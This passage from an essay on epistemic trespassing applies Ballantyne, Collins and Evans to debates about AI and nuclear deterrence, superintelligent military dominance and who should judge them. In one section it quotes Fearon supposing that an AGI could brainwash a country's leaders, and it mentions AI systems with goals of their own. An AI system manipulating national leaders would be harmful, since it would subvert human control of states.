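Ballantyne objects to people who hold confident opinions on a question outside their field, but not to people who investigate it. He thinks most trespassers should either learn the other field or limit themselves to narrower questions that their own field can answer. The second option works only if the larger question can be divided into such narrower questions, as some of the premises here can. Geologists, for example, can say how deep a tunnel must be to survive a given bomb without knowing anything about AI. The military value of superintelligence is harder to divide this way, because any list of what an attacker would have to do already depends on assumptions about what the attacker can invent.

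Experts who make judgements outside their field often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. Ballantyne describes an experiment, first done in 1908 and repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at a target under water. Researchers taught some of the boys how water bends light, and those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit the target after its depth changed. The principle helped because light bent the same way at the new depth. MAIM's advocates borrowed a principle from nuclear deterrence, and their critics replied that the conditions behind it had changed, since a government can see a missile launch but not the state of a software project.

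One objection is that someone has to decide who counts as a trespasser. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises this objection to Ballantyne's complaint that Richard Dawkins, a biologist, writes about religion. The established field may just be defending its territory. The Air Force could have dismissed RAND's economists and mathematicians as trespassers, but it gained by listening to them.

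In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) define expertise by specialised experience instead of qualifications. They count sheep farmers in Cumbria, where fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986, as experts on their flocks, although the farmers had no scientific credentials. They give scientists no special authority outside their speciality, so a computer scientist's opinion about submarines counts for no more than any other citizen's. By this standard, a sailor who has spent years hiding a submarine may be more useful than a professor of international relations, and an engineer who trains models may be more useful than someone who writes about AI policy.

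Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the work intelligently with the people who do it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans 2015) returns to the second idea. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a specialist answered the same questions, and most of the physicists who read the answers could not tell which were his. A strategist who had spent that long among AI researchers could ask them the right questions without being able to train a model. Few of the people in these exchanges have spent that long among AI researchers.

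Interactional expertise also helps prevent overconfidence. Collins and Evans argue that people just outside a scientific dispute become certain sooner than those inside it, because they hear a summary that leaves out the counter-arguments. An AI researcher may therefore be too sure that better sensors will find submarines, and a strategist may be too sure that language models are about to hit a limit.

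They also separate technical questions, such as whether the chance of dominance is 1.5% or 7.5%, from political ones, such as whether a country should accept a 2-point increase in the risk of war to reduce that chance. Strategists and AI researchers have no more say on the political questions than other citizens.

### Conditional claims, joint teams and the gap between the fields

An expert can avoid trespassing on another field by saying what would follow if that field established something. Ballantyne counts such claims as part of the expert's own field. Fearon often argues this way in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He writes that if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, he is not sure what anyone could do about it. He also writes that an AI that found every hostile intrusion in its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's communications could greatly strengthen a conventional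 attack, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He says he has no considered views on AI systems with goals of their own.

Most people writing about AI and war would do well to copy this. But Fearon begins his chapter by saying AGI is unlikely to undo the nuclear revolution and ends it by saying outright that it will not. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence. The cautious claim is easier to defend because nobody knows what AGI will be able to do.

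His argument might be restated conditionally. If a country keeps its submarines hidden and its launchers moving, and if an attacker can't test its plan, no sensible leader could be confident of disarming that country. AI researchers could then study the second condition, for example by asking whether a simulation could replace tests. The drawback is that an official may get sound conditional statements from both fields but have nobody who can say whether the conditions will hold.

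Joint teams can do better, because their members can challenge one another's assumptions before publishing. A forum post, *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, reads Ballantyne as allowing experts from different fields to work together on a question that spans those fields, and gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable power. A team on AI and nuclear forces could have officers hide dummy missile launchers while engineers searched for them with the best available AI, which would give both fields the same evidence to argue about. But the exercise would test only present-day AI, so even if the officers succeeded, it would not show that they could hide launchers from a superintelligence. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement within a team is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judged independently, especially if the team's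 members chose one another because they already agreed.

The case against any division of judgement is that neither field has the expertise to judge the most important premise. In the example, the answer was most sensitive to what a large lead would make possible. That depends on military facts that AI researchers don't know and on what future AI will be like, which nobody knows. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one speaker says that people should weigh the relevant classes of expert and move their own view towards an idealised expert consensus. That works well for vaccines, but experts on AI strategy have no consensus, and much of their disagreement is about which experts are relevant.

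An official can't remove this uncertainty by choosing a better adviser, but can work out how much it matters. If the chance of dominance given a large lead could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the starting estimate becomes a range from 0.15% to 7.5%. The threat of sabotage that halves the danger but adds 2 percentage points of war risk is a bad choice at the bottom of that range and a good one at the top. Backup power for data centres, which adds almost no risk of war, could be worth buying across most of the range.
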